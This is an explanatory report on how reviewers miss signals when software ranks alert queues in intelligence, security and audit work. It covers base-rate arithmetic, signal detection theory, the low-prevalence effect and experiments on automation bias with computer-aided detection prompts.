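# Human performance when reviewing machine-ranked alert lists in intelligence and audit work

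## How signals are missed when a machine orders the queue

Intelligence analysts, security staff and auditors all receive far more material than they have time to read, and very little of it matters. A company's ledger may hold a handful of fraudulent entries among hundreds of thousands of ordinary ones, and a computer network can produce alerts all day with only an occasional one coming from a real attack. An item that someone should act on, such as an attack, a fraudulent entry or a credible threat, is a *signal*. The share of items in a pile that are signals is its *base rate*, or prevalence.

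A person can look for signals by examining every item, which is called *exhaustive review*. The alternative is *triage*, in which a machine scores the items and the scores determine which ones a person sees, in what order, or how closely. Few dispute that triage saves labour, but its effect on missed signals is harder to work out. The machine can put some signals where nobody looks, and it also changes how common signals are among the items people do read. People read a pile with a fair number of signals differently from one with almost none.

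### Three queues

At Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research laboratory, one analyst each week sorts the security alerts that reach an internal tracking system. The analyst closes some as false alarms and promotes others for investigation, but only views the vast majority. In *Learning to Rank for Alert Triage*, Bierma, Doak and Hudson trained a model on the closed and promoted alerts and used its probability estimates to move the most important new alerts to the front of the queue. They wanted to counter *alert fatigue*, the literature's usual term for a decline in attention or response after exposure to many alerts, most of them false.

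The FBI's public tip line works on a similar principle. Paul Abbate, then the bureau's deputy director, said it often took in about 4,000 calls and emails a day and had just passed 7,000 in one day (The Washington Times, September 2024). An archived inventory of AI uses at the Department of Justice describes an algorithm that scores the tips and puts the highest-priority ones first in the queue for human review. In a later statement, included in the Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI*, the bureau's director wrote that every tip receives a "lead value" to bring the most threatening calls to its examiners. These officials were describing their own system, and Abbate's phrase "that nothing is missed" was a stated aim rather than a measured result.

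In a hypothetical audit, a firm has 200,000 journal entries, the lines in which bookkeepers record transactions. Software gives each entry a risk score. The auditors trace the 300 highest-scoring entries back to invoices and question the people who posted them. They check that the next 2,000 have plausible descriptions, and they do not review the rest.

In the tip line and the Sandia queue, the machine only *reorders* the items, and in principle a person still reaches each one. The audit has a *cut-off*, a rank below which no person looks. Everything below it, along with anything the machine closes by itself, forms the *discard pile*. The audit also *varies the scrutiny*: a person investigates an entry ranked 250th but only glances at one ranked 1,500th.

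In practice, reordering becomes a cut-off whenever items arrive faster than people can read them. If a tip line has enough staff to read 4,000 tips a day but receives 7,000, the 3,000 ranked lowest wait, and a warning about someone in danger on Tuesday may go unread until Thursday, when it is too late to help. Varied scrutiny can also become a cut-off if analysts glance at low-ranked items too quickly. An alert that an analyst viewed but neither closed nor promoted is hard to distinguish from one that nobody reviewed.

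With a cut-off there are two ways to miss a signal. The machine may rank it too low, so that nobody sees it. Or the signal makes the list, a person looks straight at it, and the person decides that it is harmless. *Machine recall* is the share of all signals that the machine places above the cut-off. The *reviewer hit rate* is the share of the signals a person sees that the person recognises. Multiplying them gives *end-to-end recall*, the share of all signals finally caught:

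end-to-end recall = machine recall × reviewer hit rate

A *miss rate* is one minus a hit rate, so interpreting it requires knowing whether it describes the machine, the reviewer or both together. When scrutiny varies by tier, the combined hit rate is the share of signals in each tier multiplied by the share reviewers recognise there, summed across tiers. Suppose that in the audit 60% of the fraudulent entries fall in the top tier, where auditors recognise 90% of them, and 25% fall in the middle tier, where auditors only glance at entries and catch 40%. The remaining 15% fall in the discard pile, where auditors catch none. The auditors then find 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.40, or 64%, of the fraudulent entries.

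When an analyst dismisses a real attack, there is usually a record with a time and a name that an investigator can find afterwards. No such record exists for a signal that was discarded before any analyst saw it. Unless the harm comes to light by itself, an organisation learns about that kind of miss only by sampling what it discarded. The misses that reach an inquiry are therefore probably a biased sample of all misses.

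### Why most alarms are false

Any detector, human or machine, sorts items into four groups: signals it flags (hits), signals it passes over (misses), harmless items it flags (false positives) and harmless items it passes over. The *hit rate* is hits divided by all signals; for a machine with a cut-off, this is its recall. The *false positive rate* is false positives divided by all harmless items. A reviewer most wants to know how likely the alert on her screen is to be real. *Precision*, the share of flagged items that are signals, measures this; the hit rate and false positive rate do not. The *false alarm share* is the share of alerts that are false, or one minus precision.

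Bayes' rule, the theorem that relates the probability of an alarm given an attack to the probability of an attack given an alarm, connects these quantities. Write b for the base rate, h for the hit rate and f for the false positive rate. Then

precision = (b × h) / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

When the base rate b is tiny and f is the false-positive rate, the false-positive term (1 − b) × f is much larger than the true-positive term. Axelsson illustrates this in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people who test positive outnumber the sick by about a hundred to one.

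Axelsson then applied the rule to intrusion detection systems, programs that watch a computer network and raise an alarm at suspected attacks. He imagined a small installation that logs 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records, for a base rate of 20 in a million (0.00002). At this base rate, precision depends mostly on the false positive rate, the share of harmless records that trigger an alarm. Even a detector that caught every intrusion, which no real detector does, would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. Lowering its hit rate to 0.70 would reduce precision only to 58%. Raising its false positive rate to 1 in 1,000 instead, a rate that would look excellent on most tests, would reduce precision to about 2%.

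The arithmetic in this argument is correct, but the inputs were assumptions, and Axelsson called his probabilities subjective. When he compared published test results with his requirement, several systems had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, though some of those that matched known attack patterns came close to meeting it. The argument is weakest on how people respond to alarms. Axelsson expected that a security officer would soon learn to ignore all alarms if only a small share were genuine, but he acknowledged that nobody had run experiments on this in computer security. He based the expectation on studies of power stations, mills and ships.

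When signals are rare, nearly every item the detector leaves unflagged is harmless, whatever its hit rate, because nearly every item was harmless to begin with. The unflagged items can be 99.9% harmless and still include most of the signals. That percentage therefore gives a manager almost no information about what the machine missed, though it is easy to misread as good news.

Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, calculated how many staff a seemingly low error rate could require. His example network takes in 2.5 terabytes a day, or some 120 million packets an hour at about 871 bytes per packet (the small unit in which networks carry data). If a detector wrongly flags 0.37% of them, it produces about 443,000 false positives an hour. At 12 alerts per analyst per hour, reviewing them all would take nearly 37,000 analysts per shift, or about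 148,000 over four shifts. Nobody runs a security centre this way, and the calculation is a worst case because it treats every flagged packet as a separate alert; Erbacher grants that analysing whole sessions is less of a problem. The order of magnitude holds despite this caveat. He also objected that nobody had validated the usual reply, that analysts can skip most false positives at a glance.

A test set with many signals can hide how often a machine's alerts will be false when signals are rare. Erbacher mentions a test set in which 40% of the items were attacks. On a set like that, a machine that catches 90% of signals and wrongly flags 4.9% of harmless items would produce alerts that are 92% genuine. If only one item in a thousand were a signal, the figure would drop to 1.8%. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes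 a detector for malicious commands that produced far more false positives than its developers expected, which they only later traced to the base rate. The paper advises against tuning the false positives away and argues that it is better to have analysts sift through them than to risk missing real attacks. That preference is sensible as long as the analysts keep sifting carefully.

Anyone comparing studies in this field also has to check how each one defines its terms. Axelsson used "false alarm rate" to mean the false positive rate, and his target was 0.001%. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) uses the phrase for the false alarm share, which was 50% in one condition and 86% in the other. Erbacher found papers that used it for the machine's miss rate or for an average of two different error rates, and a survey that treated figures computed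 by different formulas as comparable. "Sensitivity" is another name for the hit rate in medicine but means something else in the theory of human judgement.

### Where a reviewer should draw the line

Precision describes a set of alerts. To describe how a person judges a single alert, psychologists use signal detection theory, which grew out of statistical decision theory in the 1950s. Landy's handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* sets out the standard version, in which the reviewer reduces everything noticed about an item to one number, the strength of the evidence. Signals score higher on average than harmless items, but the two groups overlap. The model represents each group's scores as a bell curve of the same width and uses that width, one standard deviation, as the unit of measurement. The curve for harmless items is centred on 0, and the curve for signals is centred on a value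 called d′ ("d prime").

That distance, d′, is the reviewer's *sensitivity*, or how well they can tell signals from harmless items. The reviewer also needs a *decision threshold*, the amount of evidence required before calling an item a signal. The threshold can change while sensitivity stays the same. A reviewer with d′ = 2 and a threshold at 1 recognises 84% of signals and wrongly flags 16% of harmless items. If the threshold rises to 2, the same reviewer recognises 50% of signals and wrongly flags about 2% of harmless items. Someone who looked only at hit rates would wrongly think the reviewer had lost some ability.

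The best threshold depends on how rare signals are and on what each mistake costs. Let F be the cost of flagging a harmless item and M the cost of missing a signal, each measured against the correct answer. An ideal reviewer calls an item a signal when the evidence is more probable among signals than among harmless items by a factor of at least

β = ((1 − b) / b) × (F / M)

The part with b is the odds against any item being a signal before anyone looks at it. For two bell curves of equal width, the evidence x is exp(d′x − d′²/2) times as probable among signals as among harmless items. Setting this equal to β and taking logarithms gives the best threshold c:

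c = d′/2 + (1/d′) × [ln((1 − b)/b) + ln(F/M)]

The formula adds separate terms for the rarity of signals and the harm done by each kind of mistake. If signals and harmless items are equally common and both mistakes are equally harmful, the two logarithms are zero and the threshold sits halfway between the curves. The threshold rises as signals become rarer and falls as misses become more harmful. Landy gives the example of airport baggage screeners, for whom these factors conflict: bombs are very rare, which favours a high threshold, but missing one is a disaster, which favours a low one. He cites evidence that people choose thresholds badly when the odds are far from even, and adds in a set of NYU lecture slides that people do not combine odds and payoffs additively, although the formula requires it.

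The formula also shows why accuracy, the share of correct answers, is a bad measure for anyone who looks for rare things. If one item in a thousand is a signal, a machine that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate. Accuracy also ignores the fact that one kind of error can be worse than the other. Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, simulated a setting with equal numbers of signals and non-signals, in which a false alarm lost 15 points and a miss lost one. The most accurate threshold was right 84% of the time and earned 7.1 points, while a stricter one was right 82% of the time and earned 7.5. In threat work, misses are usually the worse error, but there too the best reviewer may well be less accurate than others.

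### Trusting alarms too much, and too little

*Base-rate neglect* is judging an alert by how suspicious it looks while ignoring how rare signals are. A patient makes this mistake when they test positive on a "99% accurate" test and assume they have a 99% chance of being ill. In a security centre, it leads people to trust alarms too much, escalate far too many items and overestimate how good the tool is.

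The *low-prevalence effect* is the rise in a reviewer's miss rate when signals are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises the best-known demonstration, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when one image in a hundred did. According to the meta-analysis by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, the decision threshold changes but sensitivity (d′) does not reliably change, so people dismiss real signals that they are able to recognise.

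Base-rate neglect amounts to a threshold that is too low for the odds of a signal, while the low-prevalence effect amounts to one that is too high, given that a miss is worse than a false alarm. If the two were equally bad, it would be right to raise the threshold for rare signals, and by a lot: with d′ = 2 and one signal per thousand items, the best threshold would be 4.45, at which a reviewer recognises fewer than 1% of the signals. A screener who misses rare items may therefore be tracking the base rate rather well, but the people who hire screeners consider a missed weapon worse than a needless bag search.

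People can be prone to both base-rate neglect and the low-prevalence effect because the two errors tend to arise in different circumstances. Base-rate neglect shows up when someone reasons from a description, such as a purchasing manager reading a vendor's accuracy figures. The low-prevalence effect comes from experience, after several hundred harmless items in a row. One organisation can easily have both, with managers who overrate the tool and analysts who have stopped believing it. Axelsson's article covers both errors. The fallacy in its title is a mistake about what an alarm means, while the operator he fears is one who ignores alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the dilemma in terms of cost, since acting on every alarm is expensive when most are false, and ignoring alarms makes the system useless. Correcting one error can also worsen the other.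 For example, telling a team that 98% of its alerts are false corrects its base-rate neglect but may give it a reason to stop looking.

Ranking introduces a third error, *automation bias*, which means following a machine's rating, or its failure to flag an item, despite contrary evidence that the reviewer could have checked. This can be hard to distinguish from sound judgment, since a rank is itself evidence. An item ranked 4,800th is less likely to be a signal than one ranked fourth, so an ideal reviewer would require stronger evidence before treating it as one. Automation bias occurs when the reviewer lets a low rank outweigh evidence in the item that should have been decisive.

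### A pile of 100,000 items

In this invented example, a pile of 100,000 items contains 100 signals, a base rate of 0.1%. Under exhaustive review, people read every item and recognise 70% of the signals. Under triage, a machine ranks the pile and people read only the top 5,000 items, which contain 90 of the signals. People recognise 85% of those 90 because signals are less rare among the items they read.

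| | Exhaustive review | Ranked list, cut at 5,000 | Random 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items read | 100,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Signals among them | 100 | 90 | 5 |
| Reviewer hit rate | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Signals found | 70 | 76.5 | 3.5 |
| Missed because nobody looked | 0 | 10 | 95 |
| Missed in plain view | 30 | 13.5 | 1.5 |

Triage finds 76.5 signals on average, compared with 70 without it, and requires a twentieth of the reading. Reviewers miss more signals within the list than the ten that fall below the cut-off, which are the ones critics of triage worry about.

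The advantage is also fragile, because a cut-off can only remove signals, and any gain over exhaustive review has to come from people reading the shorter list better. End-to-end recall under triage is machine recall times the reviewers' hit rate inside the list. At a hit rate of 0.85, triage beats exhaustive review only if machine recall exceeds 0.70/0.85, or about 0.82. If the hit rate rose from 0.70 to only 0.75, machine recall would have to exceed 0.93. If it did not rise at all, triage could not beat exhaustive review even with perfect machine recall.

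Signal detection theory gives one reason for reviewers to use a lower threshold for the machine-ranked list than for the full pile. The full pile has 100 signals in 100,000 items (0.1%), so the odds against an item being a signal are 999 to 1. The list has 90 signals in 5,000 items (1.8%), so the odds are about 55 to 1. The natural logarithms of these odds are 6.9 and 4.0. For a reviewer with d′ = 2, the best threshold is therefore lower for the list by (6.9 − 4.0)/2, or about 1.5 standard deviations. This difference doesn't depend on how serious a miss or a false alarm is, provided that each is equally serious in both piles.

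That is a large shift, and the example uses only part of it. At d′ = 2, raising the hit rate from 0.70 to 0.85 requires a shift of about half a standard deviation. A reviewer who shifted the full distance would recognise nearly 98% of the signals in the list, but would also flag about half of the harmless items. With the smaller shift, false positives still fall steeply, from some 7,000 in the full pile at a hit rate of 0.70 to about 820 in the short list at 0.85. Precision rises from 1% to 8.5%, which makes following up the flagged items much easier.

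These results assume that d′ stays at 2, but there is good reason to doubt it. The 4,910 harmless items are in the list because they resemble signals, and the machine has already removed the easy ones. Lynn and Barrett treat the similarity of targets and non-targets as a separate condition of the task, alongside base rates and payoffs, and a good ranking increases that similarity. If d′ drops to 1.5 and the reviewer still flags the same share of harmless items, the hit rate inside the list falls back to 0.70, people find about 63 signals, and triage does worse than exhaustive review. How far d′ drops depends on what information the reviewer has that the machine lacked. If both rely on the same features, the reviewer will mistake the same lookalikes for signals. An analyst can distinguish them better with additional information, for example by phoning the employee whose account logged in from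 Moscow.

### When nobody could read everything

The comparison so far has assumed that the organisation had time to review every item. At the pace of 12 alerts an hour that Erbacher used, reviewing 100,000 items would take one person about 8,300 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. Reviewing the 5,000 items in the list would take about ten weeks. If the organisation has only those ten weeks, the list should be compared with other ways of using them.

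One possible baseline is reading 5,000 items at random. That twentieth of the pile holds five signals on average, and reviewers with a hit rate of 0.70 find 3.5 of them. Even a poor ranking looks good against this baseline. If it put only 20 of the 100 signals into the list, reviewers would find 14 at the same hit rate, four times as many. The machine recall required falls from 0.82 to about 0.05.

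Another option is to spread the same hours over the whole pile, which leaves 15 seconds per item instead of five minutes. That beats the ranked list only if people can recognise more than 76.5% of signals in 15 seconds each. This sounds unlikely for a tangled set of log entries, but more plausible for a phone tip that gives a place and time. Much of the disagreement about triage arises because people compare it with different baselines. A critic and a manager can both be right about the same machine if the critic compares it with attentive reading of every item and the manager compares it with an inbox that nobody opens.

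### When people and machines miss different items

The number of signals found also depends on which ten the machine drops, which the example did not specify. With a hit rate still at 0.70, reviewers find 70 signals if they would have missed all ten anyway, 60 if they would have recognised all ten, and 63 if the two sets of misses are unrelated. When a machine filters first and people read what is left, it is therefore better for both to miss the same signals.

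When the machine filters the queue, more signals are lost if it and the person miss different items, but such differences help when the machine acts as a second reader. The FBI has also used AI in this second way. A person reads each tip first, and language-processing models then check a written synopsis for anything the person overlooked, because "people miss things", as Cynthia Kaiser, a deputy assistant director of the FBI's cyber division, told The Washington Times in June 2024. Suppose a person misses 30 of 100 signals and the machine misses ten. If the misses are unrelated, both miss only three, and 97 signals get at least one flag. If the machine's ten misses are all among the person's 30, both miss ten, and 90 signals get a flag. These figures are upper limits on how many signals are caught, since somebody still has to take the machine's flag seriously.

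One can measure whether misses coincide. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, had people search for a letter T among Ls and showed them every display twice. If misses happen at random, the share of targets missed both times should equal the first miss rate multiplied by the second. If people miss the same targets each time, it should equal the smaller of the two rates. With clear letters on a plain background, the results matched the random prediction almost exactly. The experiment involved no machine, compared people only with themselves, and used a task much simpler than an audit. But the same test could easily be applied to a machine and its reviewers by giving each the same set of known signals separately, then comparing the share that both miss with the product of their separate miss rates.

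A machine that learns from the people it assists may miss the same signals they do. The Sandia model learned what a harmless alert looks like from alerts that analysts had closed. Any real attack among them would have entered the training data as a harmless example, and a model that fit those examples well would rank the next such attack near the bottom. If used as a filter, the model would add few new misses, since the analysts were already missing that kind of attack. But it would also keep them from ever noticing their mistake, because the alerts that might have changed their minds would no longer reach them.

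## Experiments on rare signals, false alarms and machine prompts

In the hypothetical pile of 100,000 items, triage outperformed exhaustive review only because people recognised 85% of the signals in the short list but 70% in the full pile. Psychologists have tested whether real people improve this way when signals are more common, by keeping a search task the same, changing how often there is something to find, and counting the misses.

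### The low-prevalence effect

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures of overlapping objects, as cluttered as an X-ray of a suitcase. The volunteers had no time limit. As noted earlier, they missed 7% of the tools at a base rate of 50% and 30% at a base rate of 1%. At 10%, they missed 16%, according to the summary in Kunar (2022), *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. Other laboratories have replicated this low-prevalence effect many times.

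On these figures, the reviewer hit rate falls by about 13 or 14 percentage points with each tenfold drop in the base rate. The invented ranked list had a base rate 18 times that of the full pile, so a 15-point gain in the hit rate is plausible if the trend continues below 1%, the lowest base rate tested. But Wolfe and colleagues changed only how many pictures contained a tool, and the lookalikes in a ranked list should reduce the gain.

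The rarity of each kind of signal also matters. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes an airport-screening game in which players looked for 78 kinds of forbidden item. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. This is a problem for triage because a ranking can make signals fairly common in the list overall while one kind stays very rare, so reviewers who are used to finding stolen passwords may still overlook a single case of sabotage.

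The volunteers who searched for tools were novices with little at stake. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested radiologists on the same mammograms at two base rates of cancer. They chose 100 cases, 50 with a visible cancer and 50 without, and added them to a hospital's routine screening work over nine months. The added cases raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognising an added case. Nine months later, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours.

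The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. The 15 cancers missed in the clinic were hard to see but visible. All six laboratory readers found seven of them, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

The two settings differed in more than the base rate, because the laboratory readers knew that no patient was waiting for the result. Evans and colleagues argue, reasonably, that radiologists should if anything try harder when the patient is real. However, a needless recall in a laboratory harms no one, and by the threshold formula, false positives that do less harm justify a lower threshold even at the same base rate. A study that varied only the base rate would have been very hard to run. Clinicians would notice at once if a tenth of their screening patients had cancer, and researchers could not ask them to read thousands of normal cases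 in a laboratory.

A lower threshold does not fully explain the result. False positives rose only from 20% to 27%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the bell-curve model, the clinic's figures correspond to a d′ of about 1.4. A reader with that d′ who lowered the threshold enough to flag 27% of the normal cases would still miss about 23% of the cancers, almost twice as many as the laboratory readers did. This suggests that the radiologists were also better at telling cancers from normal tissue in the laboratory, though 50 cancers are too few to be sure. Caruso and colleagues, by contrast, found no reliable change in d′ across the literature.

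### Why people miss rare signals

One explanation for missed rare targets is that people respond too soon. Someone who has answered "nothing here" two hundred times in a row may press the same key again a moment before realising what was on the screen. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, let people correct their previous answer and found that they often caught such mistakes. These mistakes account for many misses in simple displays. In harder displays, people still miss rare targets even when they can correct or must confirm their answers, according to the review in Chen and Howe (2016), *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

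Another explanation is that people stop looking too early. Kunar cites eye-tracking work in which people made fewer eye movements when targets were rare, and more often failed to look at the target at all. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* cites estimates that 24% to 36% of missed targets in mammography were in areas the radiologist never searched.

When Wolfe's laboratory issued "speeding tickets" to people who answered too fast, they took longer but missed just as many targets, so haste was not the whole problem. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, suggest that people had already decided that nothing was there and were just waiting to say so. A rule that analysts must keep each alert open for at least a minute could fail in the same way.

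People also look straight at a target and dismiss it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes a traditional classification, based on eye tracking, of radiologists' misses into three kinds: the eyes never reach the target, they rest on it for less than about half a second, or the radiologist studies it at length and still does not report it. Researchers have usually found roughly equal numbers of each. The last kind is consistent with a threshold for reporting a target that has risen too far. When targets become very common, the threshold falls, and people miss fewer targets but raise more false alarms. The leading account of the effect includes both early quitting and a stricter threshold.

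Feedback on earlier answers also seems to matter. Caruso and colleagues review experiments on road hazards and on abnormal blood cells in which people became reluctant to report rare targets if they were told after each answer whether it was right. Without that feedback, the reluctance largely disappeared. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people instead widened their idea of what counted as a target as real ones became scarcer. One likely reason for the reluctance is that when targets are rare, nearly all feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. The radiologists in the clinic got no immediate feedback on the planted cases and still missed 30% of the cancers, but they already knew from years of practice how rare cancer is.

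### Malicious email and intrusion alarms

Judging an email or a login record is a different task from searching a picture, and far fewer experiments have used security material. Sawyer and Hancock (2018) varied the share of malicious messages among the emails that people judged. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* summarises their result as a logarithmic decline in detection as malicious emails became rarer, but also says that the effect appeared only when 1% of the messages were malicious. These descriptions could both be true if the decline at higher base rates was too small to detect. Either way, the clearest evidence comes from a base rate of 1%, which is still high for many security tasks.

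The base rate in training may have a separate effect. Dutt and colleagues (2012) trained two groups on simulated intrusion alarms. Real threats made up 52% of the alarms for one group and 12% for the other. Both groups were then tested on a set in which 32% were real. The group that had trained on more threats recognised more of them in the test and raised fewer false alarms. A lower threshold for calling something a threat would have increased both correct detections and false alarms, so this group had probably learned more about what a threat looks like. An analyst who learns the job on a live queue, where nearly everything is harmless, gets little practice at recognising threats.

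The 2023 intrusion-alarm experiment is the closest of these studies to the work of a security centre. Its 52 participants, recruited at a US university, played junior analysts who had to escalate or dismiss "impossible travel" alarms. An account triggers this alarm when it logs in from two cities too far apart for anyone to have travelled between them in the time. The cause may be an attack or an employee using a virtual private network, which hides the user's location. Participants saw details such as the number of failed logins and could consult a playbook with typical travel times and advice.

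Each participant judged 50 alarms, plus two that served as attention checks. Of the 50, 25 were false alarms for one group and 43 (86%) for the other; the rest were real attacks. The researchers did not tell participants these proportions or whether their decisions were right. They excluded one participant who failed an attention check, leaving 51.

| Mean (median) | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
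|---|---|---|
| Reviewer hit rate | 0.78 (0.83) | 0.69 (0.86) |
| Precision of escalated alarms | 0.80 (0.80) | 0.42 (0.33) |
| Share of correct decisions | 0.75 (0.74) | 0.76 (0.76) |
| Minutes on task | 13.95 (13.44) | 19.25 (18.76) |

The difference in hit rates was not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that there was no difference. The mean fell by nine points while the median rose by three. Each participant in the 86% group had only seven attacks to find, so each miss lowered that person's hit rate by 14 points.

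Precision fell significantly. The abstract gives the median as 47% lower, but the median fell from 0.80 to 0.33, which is 47 percentage points, or 59% in relative terms. The mean did fall by about 47% in relative terms, from 0.80 to 0.42.

Nearly all of this fall would have happened even if both groups had judged alarms in exactly the same way. The paper does not report a false positive rate, but the 50% group's mean hit rate and precision imply one of about 0.195. Applied to seven real attacks and 43 false alarms, those rates give

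(7 × 0.78) / (7 × 0.78 + 43 × 0.195) ≈ 0.39

which is slightly below the 0.42 that the 86% group achieved. Working from the share of correct decisions instead gives a false positive rate of 0.28 and a predicted precision of 0.31. The estimates differ because averages of individual ratios do not combine neatly, but both predict a fall at least as large as the one observed. The paper says the 86% group "tended to escalate more false alarms". By the second method, its members did escalate more of them, about ten each against seven, but they escalated a smaller share of those they saw, 23% against 28%. There is no sign here that a flood of false alarms made people worse at recognising one.

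The extra time is harder to interpret. The 86% group, for whom attacks were rarer, spent 21.4 seconds on each alarm and the 50% group spent 15.6. Early quitting would have made the 86% group faster. Perhaps they saw too few attacks to learn what one looked like. False alarms may also take longer to check than real attacks, in which case the mix of alarms would explain both the time and the precision. The researchers did not compare checking times for the two kinds of alarm.

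Several features of the experiment may have kept misses low. One alarm in seven was real, the session lasted about an hour, and participants got no feedback from which they could learn that attacks were rare. One participant reported escalating many doubtful alarms "so that a threat would not go unnoticed", which is much easier to keep up for 50 alarms than for a year of alarms.

### How people treat an unreliable alarm

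In that experiment, participants could use the playbook to check whether an alarm was plausible. The 2023 paper also reviews earlier experiments on alarms in other settings. Researchers told people that an alarm system was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and people responded to roughly that share of its alarms. Psychologists call this *probability matching*.

Matching the response rate to the share of real alarms is a poor strategy when nothing distinguishes the real alarms from the false ones. Suppose that 25 of 100 alarms are real. Someone who responds to a random 25 catches about six real ones and is right about 62 times in 100. Someone who ignores all of them is right 75 times, and someone who responds to all of them misses nothing. Which of these two policies is better depends on how serious a miss is, but one of them is always at least as good as matching. People who cannot check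 alarms sometimes settle on responding to all or none. When people can check, they tend to check more often and take longer, as the 86% group did.

The "cry wolf" effect occurs when people stop responding to genuine alarms after many false ones. It differs from tiredness, because a well-rested person may also ignore an alarm that has usually been wrong. Ignoring such an alarm is sometimes sound judgement, since an alarm that is nearly always false is weak evidence. It is a mistake when a quick check would have shown the alarm to be real.

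Machine misses do a different kind of harm from false alarms. Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, who studied how people work with imperfect automation, drew on a distinction between *compliance* (acting when the machine raises an alarm) and *reliance* (not acting when it doesn't). False alarms mainly weaken compliance, while misses mainly weaken reliance. But people can learn only from misses they find out about, and reviewers of a ranked queue routinely see false alarms but seldom hear about a signal that the machine ranked too low. They could come to doubt the machine's alerts while still trusting it about the items it didn't flag.

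### Misses when a prompt is absent or wrong

Computer-aided detection software marks areas of a mammogram that might contain a cancer. Experiments have tested what happens when people trust this software and it has missed something. Kunar taught students to recognise cancerous masses, then showed them 1,000 mammograms in each condition, 100 of which contained a cancer. A red box marked the cancer in 60 of these and the wrong place in 20, and the remaining 20 had no box. A quarter of the 900 normal mammograms also had a box.

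The students missed the fewest cancers when the prompt, a box on the screen, was in the right place, more when it was in the wrong place, and the most when there was no box. In the second of two experiments, where the boxes were on the screen from the start, they missed 6% of the correctly marked cancers and 29% of cancers overall, which implies that they missed at least 40% of the cancers for which the box was misplaced or absent.

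Kunar attributes this to over-reliance, but a missing box, like a low rank, is evidence that a target is absent. In this design, 26% of the images with a box contained a cancer, compared with 3% of those without, so even an ideal reviewer would miss more of the unmarked cancers.

Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, provide a better test. They replaced the boxes with a written verdict beside the image and divided 152 students among four versions of the task. Each student saw 300 mammograms, 30 of which showed a cancer. The software correctly classified two-thirds of the cancers and two-thirds of the normal images. In two versions, a message appeared only when the software suspected a cancer. In the other two, every image carried a verdict, and unflagged images were labelled "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely".

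The software made the same mistakes at the same rate in every version, so a negative verdict contained no more information than a missing message, and an ideal reviewer would have treated the two alike. But students missed more cancers when every image carried a verdict, and the difference between flagged and unflagged cancers was larger. This is good evidence of automation bias, since only the display had changed. A queue that labels low-ranked alerts "benign" may therefore do more harm than one that leaves them unlabelled.

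The results were not entirely consistent. Patterson and Kunar could not explain why students missed more of the flagged cancers when the software labelled suspicious images "Cancer Likely" and gave no message for the rest. Their study had no group that worked without software, but in earlier experiments that they cite, people missed more cancers when a prompt failed than when they had no prompts.

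The timing of a prompt can matter too. In one of Kunar's conditions, students first gave their own answer, then saw any box and answered again. They missed 21% of the cancers, compared with 29% when the boxes were there from the start, and raised no more false alarms. However, they missed slightly more of the correctly marked cancers (11% instead of 6%). Making the prompts optional worked less well. Students chose to see them only 34% of the time. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when the prompts appeared automatically, but raised fewer false alarms.

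The benefit of answering first may be smaller than it looks. It came from cancers with a misplaced box, and Kunar recorded only whether students said a cancer was present, not where. A student who mistook the contents of a misplaced box for a cancer was therefore counted as having detected the real one. Students took about half a second on their second look, compared with 1.25 seconds on the first, so few can have searched the image again. Answering first made no significant difference for cancers with no box at all, which are the closest equivalent to an attack that a triage system has ranked as harmless.

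### Attempted remedies

Wolfe's laboratory tried seven ways of reducing the low-prevalence effect, including pairs of searchers and forced delays. Only one increased the detection of rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. In that experiment, people searched 1,000 simulated bags at a base rate of 2%, with no feedback. At intervals they also searched ten bursts of 40 bags, with feedback, in which half the bags contained a target. Chen and Howe report that the bursts reduced misses at the low base rate to the level seen at the high base rate, but false alarms rose and d′ stayed about the same. Later studies of airport screeners and of specialists who examine cervical cells found that bursts also improved d′. The benefit fades within a few dozen items, so a security team would need to repeat the bursts throughout a shift.

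Adding common targets to the queue helps people find a rare one only if the common targets resemble it. Chen and Howe describe an experiment in which people found a rare tool more often when another kind of tool was common, while a water bottle that appeared in 44% of bags did not help them detect a gun that appeared in 1%. By analogy, planting easy phishing emails in a queue might not help analysts notice an employee who is secretly copying files.

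Peltier and Becker tested five versions of feedback that showed people which parts of a picture they had already searched, and only the first helped. In that experiment, people looked for the children's-book character Waldo in crowded scenes, and the feedback raised the hit rate from 65% to 76%. The second version lowered it from 66% to 53%, and the third from 71% to 59%. The last two, tested in a search for a letter T among Ls, made no reliable difference.

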